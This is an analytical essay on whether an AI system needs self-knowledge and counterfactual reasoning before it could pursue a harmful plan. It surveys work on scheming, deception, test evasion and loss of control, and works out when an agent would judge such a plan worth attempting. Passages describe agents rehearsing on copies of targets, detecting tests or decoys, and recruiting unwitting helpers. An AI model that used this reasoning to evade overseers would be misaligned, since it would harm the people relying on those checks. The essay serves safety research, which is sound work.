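# Self-knowledge and counterfactual reasoning as prerequisites for AI systems to pursue harmful plans

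## The claim and the ideas it rests on

One question in AI safety is whether an AI system could deliberately harm people, and what abilities it would need first. A harmful plan is a sequence of actions that would seriously harm people and that a system chooses for their expected results. Some researchers hold that a system could carry out a harmful plan of its own only if it could explain what it knows, tell when that knowledge applies, and reason about how its beliefs would fail.

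The claim is that a system needs all three abilities to do harm in this particular way, though a system that has them might still be harmless. If the claim is right, developers could test for the abilities and, if one is missing, argue that the system is safe. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

The closest early statement of the claim is in *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020), which divides all systems, human or artificial, into two types. Type II systems can form hypotheses about what could happen, what could have happened and why, and can simulate "what I could do" and "what I could have done". The paper classes all other systems, including the AI systems of its time, as Type I. In this account, a Type I system cannot betray anyone. It may look treacherous and may even threaten human existence, but the cause is then bad or malicious design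 by people. Great intelligence does not by itself make a system Type II. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) draws the line at the ability to consciously create and understand "explanatory knowledge", which is closer to requiring that a system be able to explain what it knows.

*Error-Correction for AI Safety* describes Type II systems as those able to act intentionally, offers what-if reasoning as a working definition of acting intentionally, and infers that a system without what-if reasoning cannot betray. This follows from the definitions, for which the authors claim no special merit. But the definitions can't establish whether a real system with patchy what-if reasoning could pursue a harmful aim for weeks.

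### The three abilities

A locksmith who picks an ordinary front-door lock can explain why her pick works. Inside the lock, a row of spring-loaded pins stops the cylinder from turning until a key lifts each pin to the right height. The pick lifts the pins one after another, while a slight twist on the cylinder holds each in place.

She also knows which locks the pick fits. It will open most doors on the street but is no use on a keypad, which has no pins to lift. She can say what would go wrong if the lock were a different make. Some makers cut a narrow waist into their pins, which makes the cylinder turn a few degrees and stick when someone picks the lock. Someone who mistook this lock for an ordinary one would think the job was nearly done and keep twisting. Because the locksmith can work this out, she knows that a cylinder stuck this way would mean she had misjudged the lock.

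A person can have some of these abilities without the others. An apprentice locksmith may open locks by feel without being able to explain how the pins work. Someone who has read the manual may explain the mechanism perfectly but not realise that his hands are too clumsy to pick the lock.

They may also occur separately in AI systems. These systems are mostly language models, programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. To turn input text into output text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Plans mainly concern agents, which are models that act over many steps as well as answering questions, using tools to do things like run code or browse the web.

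Explaining locks is also different from explaining oneself. A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. People sometimes confabulate, meaning they give a plausible explanation of their behavior that does not reflect its real cause, and models can do the same. A model could teach lock-picking very well and still confabulate about why it chose one pick over another.

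### Accidents, human direction and the system's own plans

People can come to harm through an AI system in several ways, and the claim concerns only one of them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from Google DeepMind, sort the cases largely by which party, if any, is the adversary. In a mistake, none is. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. In misuse, the adversary is a human user, such as a hacker who has a model help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. (They add structural risks, where harm arises among many people and systems and no single one is at fault.)

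Harmful plans are only one kind of misalignment. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment also include a program that rejects loan applicants from minority groups too often and an assistant that agrees with whatever its user thinks, neither of which needs a plan. Their story of a coding system is closer to a harmful plan. The system earns a reward for each of its changes that goes into use, and it comes to pursue accepted changes instead of good code. Once its developers trust it with more permissions, it slips in a flaw that lets it release code without oversight.

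Shah and colleagues interpret "knowingly" very broadly. For them, a model can know a reason for its output without being able to put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, to detect that reason. A system could therefore do harm knowingly without being able to explain anything. Anyone who thinks a harmful plan requires the ability to explain has to show that planning takes more than knowledge in this broad sense.

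When a human does the planning, these abilities may matter much less. A burglar who hires the apprentice can supply the judgement the apprentice lacks by choosing the house and calling off the job when the lock looks wrong. Proof that a model lacked self-knowledge would therefore give little reassurance about misuse. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, points out that the same dangerous capability can often serve either a human's instructions or the system's own goals. A case can also involve both. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

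Observers can also misclassify a case, for example by mistaking a large accidental blackout for sabotage. Aliman and colleagues, drawing on moral psychology, warn that the more harm people see a machine cause, the more readily they attribute intention to it.

### Being able and being disposed

Safety researchers distinguish between an AI system's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains propensities, for capabilities that undermine human control, as how often and why AI systems use them. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, makes finer distinctions and traces deception to an incentive that training creates, a capability, and a trigger in the situation. The capability includes the system's ability to perceive the world and itself, to plan, and to carry out the plan.

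The claim about self-knowledge is only about a model's capabilities. A model that has these abilities may never use them for harm, and good behaviour is weak evidence that a model lacks them, since it may have had no reason to misbehave.

Abilities come in degrees and vary by task. A locksmith may be good at judging which front doors she can open but bad at judging which safes she can. Saying that a system "lacks the ability" therefore usually means that it falls below some level on some kind of task, and the claim is incomplete without specifying that level. Small differences in reliability can matter a lot over a long plan. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 35% of the time. If each step has a 99% chance, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that can tell which step is likely to fail can prepare for the failure or choose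 another route, which is one reason to think that carrying out plans requires self-knowledge.

### Self-knowledge and introspection

Self-knowledge is a system's accurate information about what it knows, what it can do, how it behaves and why. It overlaps with situational awareness, which some authors propose as a separate prerequisite. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is an AI model and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. Part of self-knowledge is knowing the knowledge boundary, the line between what a model can answer correctly and what it cannot. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's grasp of this line by counting the questions it answers correctly and says it can answer, together with the questions it gets wrong and says it cannot answer. For agents, the relevant knowledge is partly about their surroundings.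 *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for agents, treats reasoning about one's own knowledge relative to the environment as "a prerequisite for effective self-reasoning".

A model can get self-knowledge from external evidence, such as training text about similar models or a record of its earlier failures. Introspection is self-knowledge drawn from a system's own internal states, rather than from evidence an outsider could use equally well.

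Researchers disagree about that last condition. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, don't require it. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Temperature, for example, is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model could correctly infer from its own erratic sentences that its temperature is high, but anyone else who read the sentences could infer the same. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than anything a third party could do with equal or less computation.

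*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) favors the stricter definition and prefers terms such as "self-modeling" for a model's predictions of how it would respond in some scenario. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) goes further and requires an introspecting model to represent its states as states, much as a person can notice that she is angry as well as be angry. Every computation in a language model runs over its internal states, so a task that depends on those states may require only the model's ordinary processing.

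The source of a model's self-knowledge may not matter for planning. A locksmith who keeps a notebook of failed jobs knows her limits well enough to avoid locks she can't open. Introspection would matter more when a model benefits from knowing something about itself that its overseers can't find out as easily.

### Calibration and discriminatory power

Much of the research on models' knowledge of their limits uses their stated confidence. Suppose two models each face ten questions and, before answering, state their chance of getting each one right. Both then get seven right and three wrong.

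| | Confidence on the seven it gets right | Confidence on the three it gets wrong | Average confidence minus success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 22 points | 1 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Of the things given 70%, about 70% should succeed, and for Model A exactly 70% do. Model B is overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measure overconfidence as in the fourth column, by subtracting the true success rate from the predicted one. A common alternative, which Li and colleagues use, sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap in each band, weighted by the number of answers in it:

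calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For Model B this gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. For Model A it gives zero.

Yet Model A's confidence doesn't indicate which questions it will fail. Discriminatory power is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will pass from those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Model A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance, while Model B scores a perfect 1. If Model B had been more confident in one wrong answer than in two of the right ones, 19 of the 21 pairs would be in order and it would score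 about 0.90.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean the ranking of successes above failures, so Model B would count as well calibrated in that paper but badly calibrated in most others.

Which property helps an agent more depends on how much it loses by failing. In a cyberattack, to use Barkan and colleagues' example, a failed action can lead to detection. Suppose first that a success gains one point and a failure loses one. Any task with more than a 50% chance of success is then worth trying, so both models try all ten and finish four points ahead. If a failure instead loses ten points, a task is worth trying only when the chance of success is above 91%. Model A declines all ten tasks, while Model B attempts only the seven it can do and gains seven points, even though its confidence estimates are inflated. Barkan and colleagues also distinguish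 confidence stated before an attempt from confidence in an answer already given. A planner needs the first kind because it has to decide whether to act.

### Three kinds of causal question

Reasoning about how a belief would fail is a kind of causal reasoning, and causal questions differ in how much they demand.

Some questions are about which things occur together, and others are about what would happen if something were changed. A locksmith may notice that locks with scratched faces open quickly, but this pattern can mislead her about what scratching a lock would do. Old locks have both scratched faces and worn pins, and the worn pins make them easy to open. Scratching the face of a new lock would make it no easier to open. An intervention sets something to a chosen value from outside, to work out what would follow. To predict the result of an intervention, she needs a causal model, which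 represents which things affect which and can be used to predict what happens when one of them is changed.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something in it been different. For example, if a lock took the locksmith twenty minutes to open yesterday, she might ask whether a thinner pick would have opened it in five. Answering this requires more than answering the question about intervention, because she must take into account what she learned from yesterday's lock, such as its one stiff pin, while imagining a different pick.

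Planning concerns the future, and "what follows if I do this?" is a question about intervention. A planner may not also need to answer counterfactual questions about how the past might have gone, though these are clearly useful to an agent that wants to learn why its last attempt failed. The type of reasoning that Aliman and colleagues describe does not separate the two kinds of question.

### Kinds of evidence

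There is plenty of evidence on these questions, but it is poorly connected. Much of it comes from research on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that many evaluations report performance figures without linking them to that risk, while more conceptual work rarely checks whether the abilities it assumes are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, so measuring each ability separately may not be enough to judge their combined effect.

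Each method also has its own weakness. Arguments can establish what a plan requires under a given definition of a plan, but a reader who rejects the definition can reject the conclusion. Mathematical results are firmer but hold only for systems that meet their assumptions. When experimenters question a model, it may confabulate or repeat answers from its training text. They can test introspection more directly by altering the model's internal states and checking whether its reports change, but a model does not meet those conditions in ordinary use. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, can measure counterfactual reasoning, but in exercises where nothing is at stake for the model. Researchers can use safety tests to look for dangerous behaviour directly, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and one that fails a task might have passed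 with better instructions or tools. Incidents involve real agents and real consequences, but investigators mostly have just a log of actions, which may be consistent with a plan, a mistake or an over-literal reading of an instruction.

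## Arguments about which abilities a harmful plan needs

Several groups of researchers have published lists of what an AI system would need before it could deliberately cause harm. The lists concern different harms, from cheating on a safety test to taking over the world, so they do not match exactly. No list fully includes all three abilities in the claim: explaining what one knows, knowing when that knowledge applies, and reasoning about how one's beliefs would fail.

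### The published lists

The Type II systems described by Aliman and colleagues have each ability to some degree. Their hypotheses about why things happen are a kind of explanation, simulating "what I could do" involves some self-knowledge, and asking what-if questions is a step towards asking how a belief would fail. But the definition doesn't require a Type II system to be right about what it could do, or to ask what-if questions about its own beliefs. Aliman and colleagues treat harm that such a system causes by its own mistake as a separate risk from harm that it causes on purpose, and they deny that Type II systems are inherently more dangerous than Type I systems.

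The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), asks when an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it would seek power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He sorts the conditions into three groups:

- **Agency.** The AI can search over plans, choose between them and carry them out. Planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand, it sticks to the plan it chose, and the plans it considers include a rogue one.
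- **Motivation.** The AI cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- **Incentives.** Going rogue looks better to the AI overall than its best alternative.

The condition that planning drives behaviour is easy to overlook. A language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects.

Carlsmith's list of conditions does not include the ability to explain. It includes knowledge of the world because an AI has to recognise a path to power before it can consider taking it. Knowledge of the AI's own limits matters only for estimating its chances of success. An earlier post of his, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that this estimate is "at least decently well-calibrated" and adds that the assumption can be relaxed. Calibration is therefore a simplifying assumption in his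 argument, and most of the other conditions would still apply without it.

Scheming, or knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim the developers did not intend, requires more if it begins during training. The model has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It has to care about what happens after the current episode, the stretch of activity being scored. It also has to expect that scoring well now will bring it, or other AI systems, more power later. But it may not need to know much else about its own situation. A model could reason that good scores will serve its aims whichever model it is and whatever the year.

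Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give a shorter list of requirements for scheming: misalignment, strategic reasoning and situational awareness. They divide situational awareness into a general understanding of training, testing and deployment, and a running copy's ability to tell which of these it is in. Neither part requires a model to know its own limits, since it could recognise a test and still misjudge whether it can pass. Aliman and colleagues describe Type II systems as conscious, but Kovařík and colleagues set consciousness and "true understanding" aside. For their purposes, a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

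The survey *AI Deception* has the most detailed list of abilities. It adapts its account from theories of workplace fraud and holds that deception occurs only when incentive, capability and trigger are all present. Capability includes perceiving, planning and performing. Perceiving requires self-knowledge (of the system's abilities and limits), a model of the world that can predict causes and simulate outcomes, situational awareness, and theory of mind (the ability to infer what others believe and intend). Planning covers long-term planning, strategic reasoning and sticking to a goal. Performing covers persuasion and the use of tools.

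This list includes knowing one's limits, but the survey is inconsistent about whether deception requires it. It calls the three groups of abilities "essential", yet one of its diagrams presents them as abilities that "correlate with deception", and its discussion of self-knowledge is mostly about how such knowledge could help a model anticipate oversight or hide weaknesses. The survey also defines deception by its effects, as signals that reliably mislead people in ways that benefit the system. A system could meet that definition without knowing anything about itself, so under it self-knowledge can't be strictly necessary.

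Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, divide situational awareness into five ascending levels. A model at the top level predicts its own behaviour, models the limits of its reasoning and reasons counterfactually about itself. They say this is the level at which a model could behave well while keeping different aims. But their scheme gives little reason to think that deception requires the top level. A model one level down can already deduce that pleasing its evaluators will get it deployed, which is enough reason to put on an act.

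Sahoo and colleagues also argue that general improvements in reasoning will improve a model's reasoning about itself, because valid rules of inference apply to every subject. These rules guarantee a true conclusion only from true premises, however. An agent that overrates its skill at each step of a plan can reason validly and still reach a false conclusion about the whole plan.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control: acting as an agent, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying or adapting itself. It defines them by what a system observably does. It also notes that experts disagree about which combination of these capabilities loss of control would require, and at what levels.

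| List | Explaining what it knows | Knowing its limits | Reasoning about how its beliefs would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliman and colleagues | Partly: hypotheses about why | Partly: "what I could do" | Partly: what-if questions in general |
| Carlsmith | No | Only as an assumption, in the earlier version | No |
| Kovařík and colleagues | No | No | No |
| *AI Deception* | No | Yes | Partly: simulating outcomes |
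| Sahoo and colleagues | Partly: hypotheses about its own behaviour | Yes | Mostly: counterfactual reasoning about itself |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Partly: information about itself | No |

Even if the lists agreed, that would prove little, because they are based on much of the same literature. Still, it is striking that most of them omit the ability to explain, which comes first in the claim.

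### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that a harmful plan needs self-knowledge could mean three things. Self-knowledge could be logically necessary, so that nothing a system did without it would count as making a harmful plan. It could be necessary for success against opposition, so that guards or monitoring software would stop any system that tried without it. Or it could merely help. The lack of an ability rules out attempts only if that ability is logically necessary.

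A system that chooses a plan for its expected results must connect actions with results and prefer one course to another. This takes the simplest, forward-looking kind of what-if reasoning, so Aliman and colleagues are right to that extent. But the three abilities in the claim go well beyond this minimum.

**Explaining what one knows** is helpful for most harmful plans but not logically necessary. The apprentice who opens locks by feel can plan a burglary, because he expects the door to open and wants what is behind it. Explanation becomes more useful when other people might oppose the plan. A burglar may have to tell a suspicious neighbour why he is kneeling at the door, though a plausible lie will serve him better than a true account of how locks work. Understanding the mechanism helps him most when he meets an unfamiliar lock.

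**Knowing when one's knowledge applies** isn't logically necessary for planning either, since overconfident people make plans all the time. It is more plausibly necessary for success. If a single failed step sets off an alarm, an agent that can't tell which steps it is likely to fail will eventually set one off. A more skilled agent will take longer to do so, and one that can complete every step doesn't need to know its limits.

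**Reasoning about how one's beliefs would fail** matters most when opponents plant false evidence. Antivirus companies set up honeypots, decoy computers that look like real targets, and some viruses try to detect them before attacking. An agent that never considers what it would see if a target were a decoy is likely to be fooled by a good one. Without decoys or other surprises, it could complete a simple plan without questioning its beliefs. Even when there are decoys, a virus can check for them by following a rule that its human author wrote, without understanding why the rule works.

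### When a plan is worth attempting

How an agent's self-knowledge affects its choices can be worked out with a little arithmetic. Suppose an agent can either attempt a harmful plan or carry on with its ordinary work. Compared with ordinary work, success would leave it better off by an amount B, and failure would leave it worse off by C. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is

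pB − (1 − p)C

The attempt is worth making, by the agent's own standards, when this is above zero. That means pB > (1 − p)C, or p(B + C) > C, which gives the rule

p > C / (B + C)

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who thinks she has a 50-50 chance of stealing about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. B is what the money would be worth to her in that life, minus both her reluctance to lie and steal and the value to her of keeping her job. C is how much worse off she would be if she failed, for example because the police caught her. With even odds, the theft is worth attempting only if B is larger than C.

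Suppose that B is 1 and C is 9, so that the agent should attempt a plan only if its chance of success is above 90%. The plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the agent has an independent 98% chance of success at each. The whole plan then has about a 67% chance of success (0.98²⁰), and its expected value is 0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 9, or about −2.3. An agent that knew this would carry on with its ordinary work.

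An agent that believes its chance of success at each step is 99.5% expects the whole plan to succeed about 90.5% of the time, which is just above the threshold, so it goes ahead. It overestimates its chance at each step by 1.5 percentage points, and these errors compound into an overestimate of about 24 points for the whole plan.

The agent has made a bad choice by its own standards, but that choice still endangers other people. An agent with accurate self-knowledge would never have tried, while the overconfident one tries and succeeds two times in three. Failed attempts can do harm too. The agent has an 82% chance of completing the first ten steps, so if the damage starts halfway through, most attempts will cause some harm.

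Poor self-knowledge can also prevent harm if an agent underestimates its own ability. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success at each step would complete the plan about 98% of the time. If it thinks its chance at each step is only 99%, it will expect to complete the plan about 82% of the time and decline. Experiments that ask real models to predict their own success can test whether they tend to be overconfident or underconfident.

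Errors in an agent's estimates of success can cause extra attempts even if they cancel out on average. Suppose an agent attempts only plans it rates above 90%, and it considers a hundred plans that each have a 67% chance of success. If it overrates some, underrates others, and puts ten above 90%, it will attempt those ten. The plans it underrates don't offset this, because it would have declined them even with accurate estimates.

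Overconfidence is an advantage in some conditions, so experience may not cure it. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gains r. If both do, each loses c and the more capable one gains r. Each individual misjudges its rival's capability and may also overrate or underrate its own.

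In one version of the model, with errors that follow a bell curve, overconfidence takes over the population whenever r is more than about 0.7 times c. Overconfident individuals sometimes win by default because stronger but more cautious rivals don't make a claim, and they don't walk away from fights they would have won. The payoffs in the 20-step example correspond to r = 10 and c = 9, since winning a fight would add 1 and losing it would subtract 9. With r about 1.1 times c, overconfidence would spread in the model, but the 20-step plan had no cautious rivals to give way. Developers don't usually train AI agents through contests like these, so the model mainly shows that competition doesn't necessarily eliminate false beliefs about oneself.

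Self-knowledge can also improve the plan itself. Suppose the agent that fails 2% of its steps learns to recognise three out of four of these failures in advance and finds another way to do those steps. Its failure rate drops to 0.5% per step, and the plan now succeeds about 90% of the time. Knowing only its overall chances would have kept this agent from acting, but with the same payoffs, acting is now worthwhile because the agent can predict and avoid most of its failures. So it is hard to say in general whether better self-knowledge makes an agent safer.

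The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Suppose success is worth 10 to the agent, failure 0 and ordinary work 9, which gives the B and C above. If ordinary work were worth only 5, B and C would both be 5 and the threshold would fall to 50%. The agent with accurate self-knowledge would then attempt the 67% plan too. Carlsmith suggests that developers could influence this choice by making the harmless option more attractive to the AI.

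He also distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, where an attempt is very likely to succeed, from the harder kind. Classic arguments about AI risk often involve a system so powerful that it could take over the world with little chance of failure. Such a system hardly needs to know its limits, because almost any estimate of its chances would justify an attempt. An agent with nothing to lose doesn't need to know them either, because when C is zero, any chance of success is enough.

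### Deception without reasoning

Some varieties of barnyard grass, a weed, look like rice. Farmers weeding by hand pull up the plants they recognise as weeds, and the best imitations survive to produce seed. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes how false flax resembles cultivated flax in appearance, maturation time and seed size. Kovařík and colleagues use this kind of mimicry to argue that deception doesn't require reasoning, since the farmer leaves the weed in the ground even though it never thought about deceiving anyone.

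They give two examples from computing. In one, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned only to look as if it was grasping the object. In the other, experimenters tried to keep digital organisms from copying themselves too quickly by checking their copying rates during certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except during the tests.

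One reply is that none of these is a harmful plan. The weed came to look like rice because farmers unintentionally selected for the resemblance, not because it foresaw the result. This is correct, but it defends the claim only by limiting it to planned harm. If an AI system could do serious damage the way a weed does, proving that it couldn't plan would offer little protection.

A better reply is that mimicry is limited, because it takes many rounds of selection against much the same test. When farmers began to use herbicides, looking like rice didn't help, and weeds had to evolve resistance over further generations. A weed can't adapt in advance to a method its ancestors never faced. A plan that has to work the first time, against opponents who respond in new ways, seems to need something more like reasoning.

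AI training, however, provides many rounds. If developers penalise a model whenever a particular test catches it misbehaving, they may end up selecting for behaviour that passes the test. Kovařík and colleagues warn that attempts to train away unwanted behaviour can produce behaviour that looks strategic even if it isn't deliberate. The mimicry objection is therefore strong for tests a system has met many times in training, but weak for long plans in unfamiliar conditions.

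### Borrowed knowledge

A system may not need an ability if someone else has it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode. The cars didn't need any understanding of regulators because the people behind the software had it. An AI agent could likewise get what it lacks from a human, another AI system or a database. For example, it might pay a locksmith to assess a door by claiming to have lost its owner's keys. The locksmith would supply the knowledge without knowing about the plan, which would still be the agent's own.

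Defenders of the claim can reply that the knowledge is still necessary, but that the group has it instead of the agent. That may be true, but then a developer who tests a model by itself and finds that it doesn't know its limits has learned little about the same model with internet access and a budget.

Borrowing has drawbacks for the agent, though, because a helper may refuse, make mistakes or report the request. Carlsmith points out that AI systems have to be able and motivated to work together, and that developers can monitor the messages between them. Copies of the same model are most likely to share aims, but they will probably share blind spots too, so an agent may learn little about its own limits by asking a copy.

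### Practice instead of introspection

An agent can also learn its limits from a record of its attempts, as the locksmith does from her notebook of failed jobs. If the overconfident agent from the 20-step example practises one kind of step 200 times, it will expect about one failure. Its real success rate is 98%, so it will fail four times on average. The chance of it seeing one failure or none is about 9%, so it will probably discover that its estimate is wrong.

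An agent therefore still needs self-knowledge, but it can get it through practice instead of introspection for steps it can safely rehearse. Someone can practise on a lock at home, but can't practise getting past a particular guard without alerting him. Software is easier to rehearse on, because an agent can often build a copy of its target and fail there without consequences. However, 200 attempts on a copy may leave traces that defenders can look for.

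### Skill without explanation

People are often good at things they can't explain. In a simple example from Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals follow the single rule of claiming a resource if they seem stronger than their rival. They act as if they had calculated the expected value of a fight and compared it with the risk, without making that much harder calculation or being able to explain it.

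Aliman and colleagues' own paper gives a reason to doubt that planners must be able to explain themselves. Drawing on creativity research, they suggest that the unconscious steps behind some insights are lost before the insight reaches awareness, so a person can't trace where it came from. They class humans as Type II systems. If Type II systems can't always say how they reached an idea, the ability to betray someone can't depend on being able to explain every idea that goes into the betrayal.

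Defenders can answer that unexplained skill is brittle. The apprentice who opens locks by feel may be helpless with a new kind of lock that feels different, while someone who understands the mechanism can work out what to try. This is a good argument that understanding helps with long plans in changing conditions. But understanding a mechanism well enough to use it is different from being able to explain it, and opening the lock requires only the first. Explaining becomes important when an agent has to hand part of a plan to someone else, because an apprentice who works only by feel will struggle to write instructions.

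## Mathematical results on causal and counterfactual knowledge

Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent that copes with enough different situations must contain a model of how its surroundings work. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. A controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy that theorem while hardly needing a model, so the theorem is weaker than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Newer theorems set stricter conditions on the agent, and they show fairly precisely how much causal knowledge different kinds of competence require.

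### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, studied an agent that makes a single decision in an environment whose parts affect one another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's regret is what it loses by not using the best one:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

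The environment then changes. A change can fix a variable at one value, shift it or flip it, or do any of these with some probability. The agent learns what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. If its regret is zero under every such change, its choices determine the entire causal structure behind its utility, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximation that may miss some weak causal links, and the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with a good approximate causal model can work out policies with low regret.

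The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best choice flips. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to pick a lock that it can't inspect. It gains one point if it picks a lock with worn pins, loses one if the pins are sound, and gets nothing for walking away. An experimenter wants to know p, the chance that making a lock old would leave it with worn pins. She announces that she will make the lock old with probability q, and will otherwise fit it with sound pins. On average, picking the lock is then worth

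q(p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

points, so the agent should pick it when q is above 1/(2p). If the agent switches from walking away to picking at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. (If p were below a half, she would have to mix in worn pins instead of sound ones.)

She can do the same with an intervention that makes the lock new. If she then gets 0.3 for the chance of worn pins, age affects wear. She can also compare scratching the lock's face with polishing it. If the agent switches at the same point both times, scratches don't affect wear. She learns all this only from whether the agent would pick the lock, without looking at the pins. An agent that gets all these choices right must therefore contain the information in some form.

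The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for longer causal chains. To control its utility despite disturbances, the agent must know how the immediate causes of that utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

The theorem applies only to agents that choose well under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, including variables they can't observe. It also assumes that no single policy is best in all versions of the environment, because an agent could then use that policy without learning anything. It exempts a negligible set of finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the results but not their average.

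The 2024 theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that affects its utility. A doctor who sorts patients by risk roughly meets this condition, since sorting them doesn't change who is ill. Almost all harmful plans violate it, as when a burglar breaks a window and this changes what the neighbours do next, so the theorem does not cover them.

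Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their version covers agents that change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves around and works on products. They also identify conditions under which they can recover the full causal model from one robust agent's choices and use it to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

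### Reaching distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can face many different goals in a fixed environment. Each goal is made of subgoals that the agent must reach in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. The agent has a maximum failure rate, δ, if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

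They prove that the policy of such an agent determines a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. Other researchers use the term more broadly. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, point out, some of the literature reserves it for simulators that support counterfactual reasoning, and the theorem promises nothing that rich. If P is the true chance that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

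√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that picking a certain lock works 80% of the time and that the agent's failure rate is 10%. If the agent can manage goals of depth 11, the estimate will be within about 19 percentage points of the truth. At depth 101, it will be within 6 points, or within 8 if the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. An agent that can reach distant goals must therefore contain a fairly accurate model, even if it often fails.

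This proof also relies on the point at which the agent switches its choice. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways: the lock opens at most k times in a series of tries, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. A competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is low and on "at most k" when k is high. If it switches when k is around 80 in a series of 100 tries, the chance of opening the lock on each try is about 80%.

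The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work immediately, but not how likely. If it picks a lock instead of forcing it, the chances of success could be 80% for picking and 20% for forcing, or 3% and 2%. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even partial information about the true probabilities from such an agent's policy. A good record on one-step tasks is therefore poor evidence of a world model. Harmful plans usually have many steps, so this exception covers few agents that carry them out successfully.

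Under the formula, the agent may also know little about rare events. With a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the error for an event with a 1% chance can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent treats the event as impossible. In a burglary, a rare event such as a silent alarm could matter most.

Real agents are also less consistent than the theorem requires. Richens, Abel and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

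An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new conditions. If two features of an environment always go together, an agent can reach its goals there without knowing which one causes the other. For example, a locksmith who always works in the same town can rely on scratched locks opening easily. She needs to know why they do only if someone starts scratching new locks. People who oppose a plan may change conditions in this way, for example by setting up decoys, so an agent needs to know what causes what to carry out a plan against active opponents.

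### Chance, hidden facts and average performance

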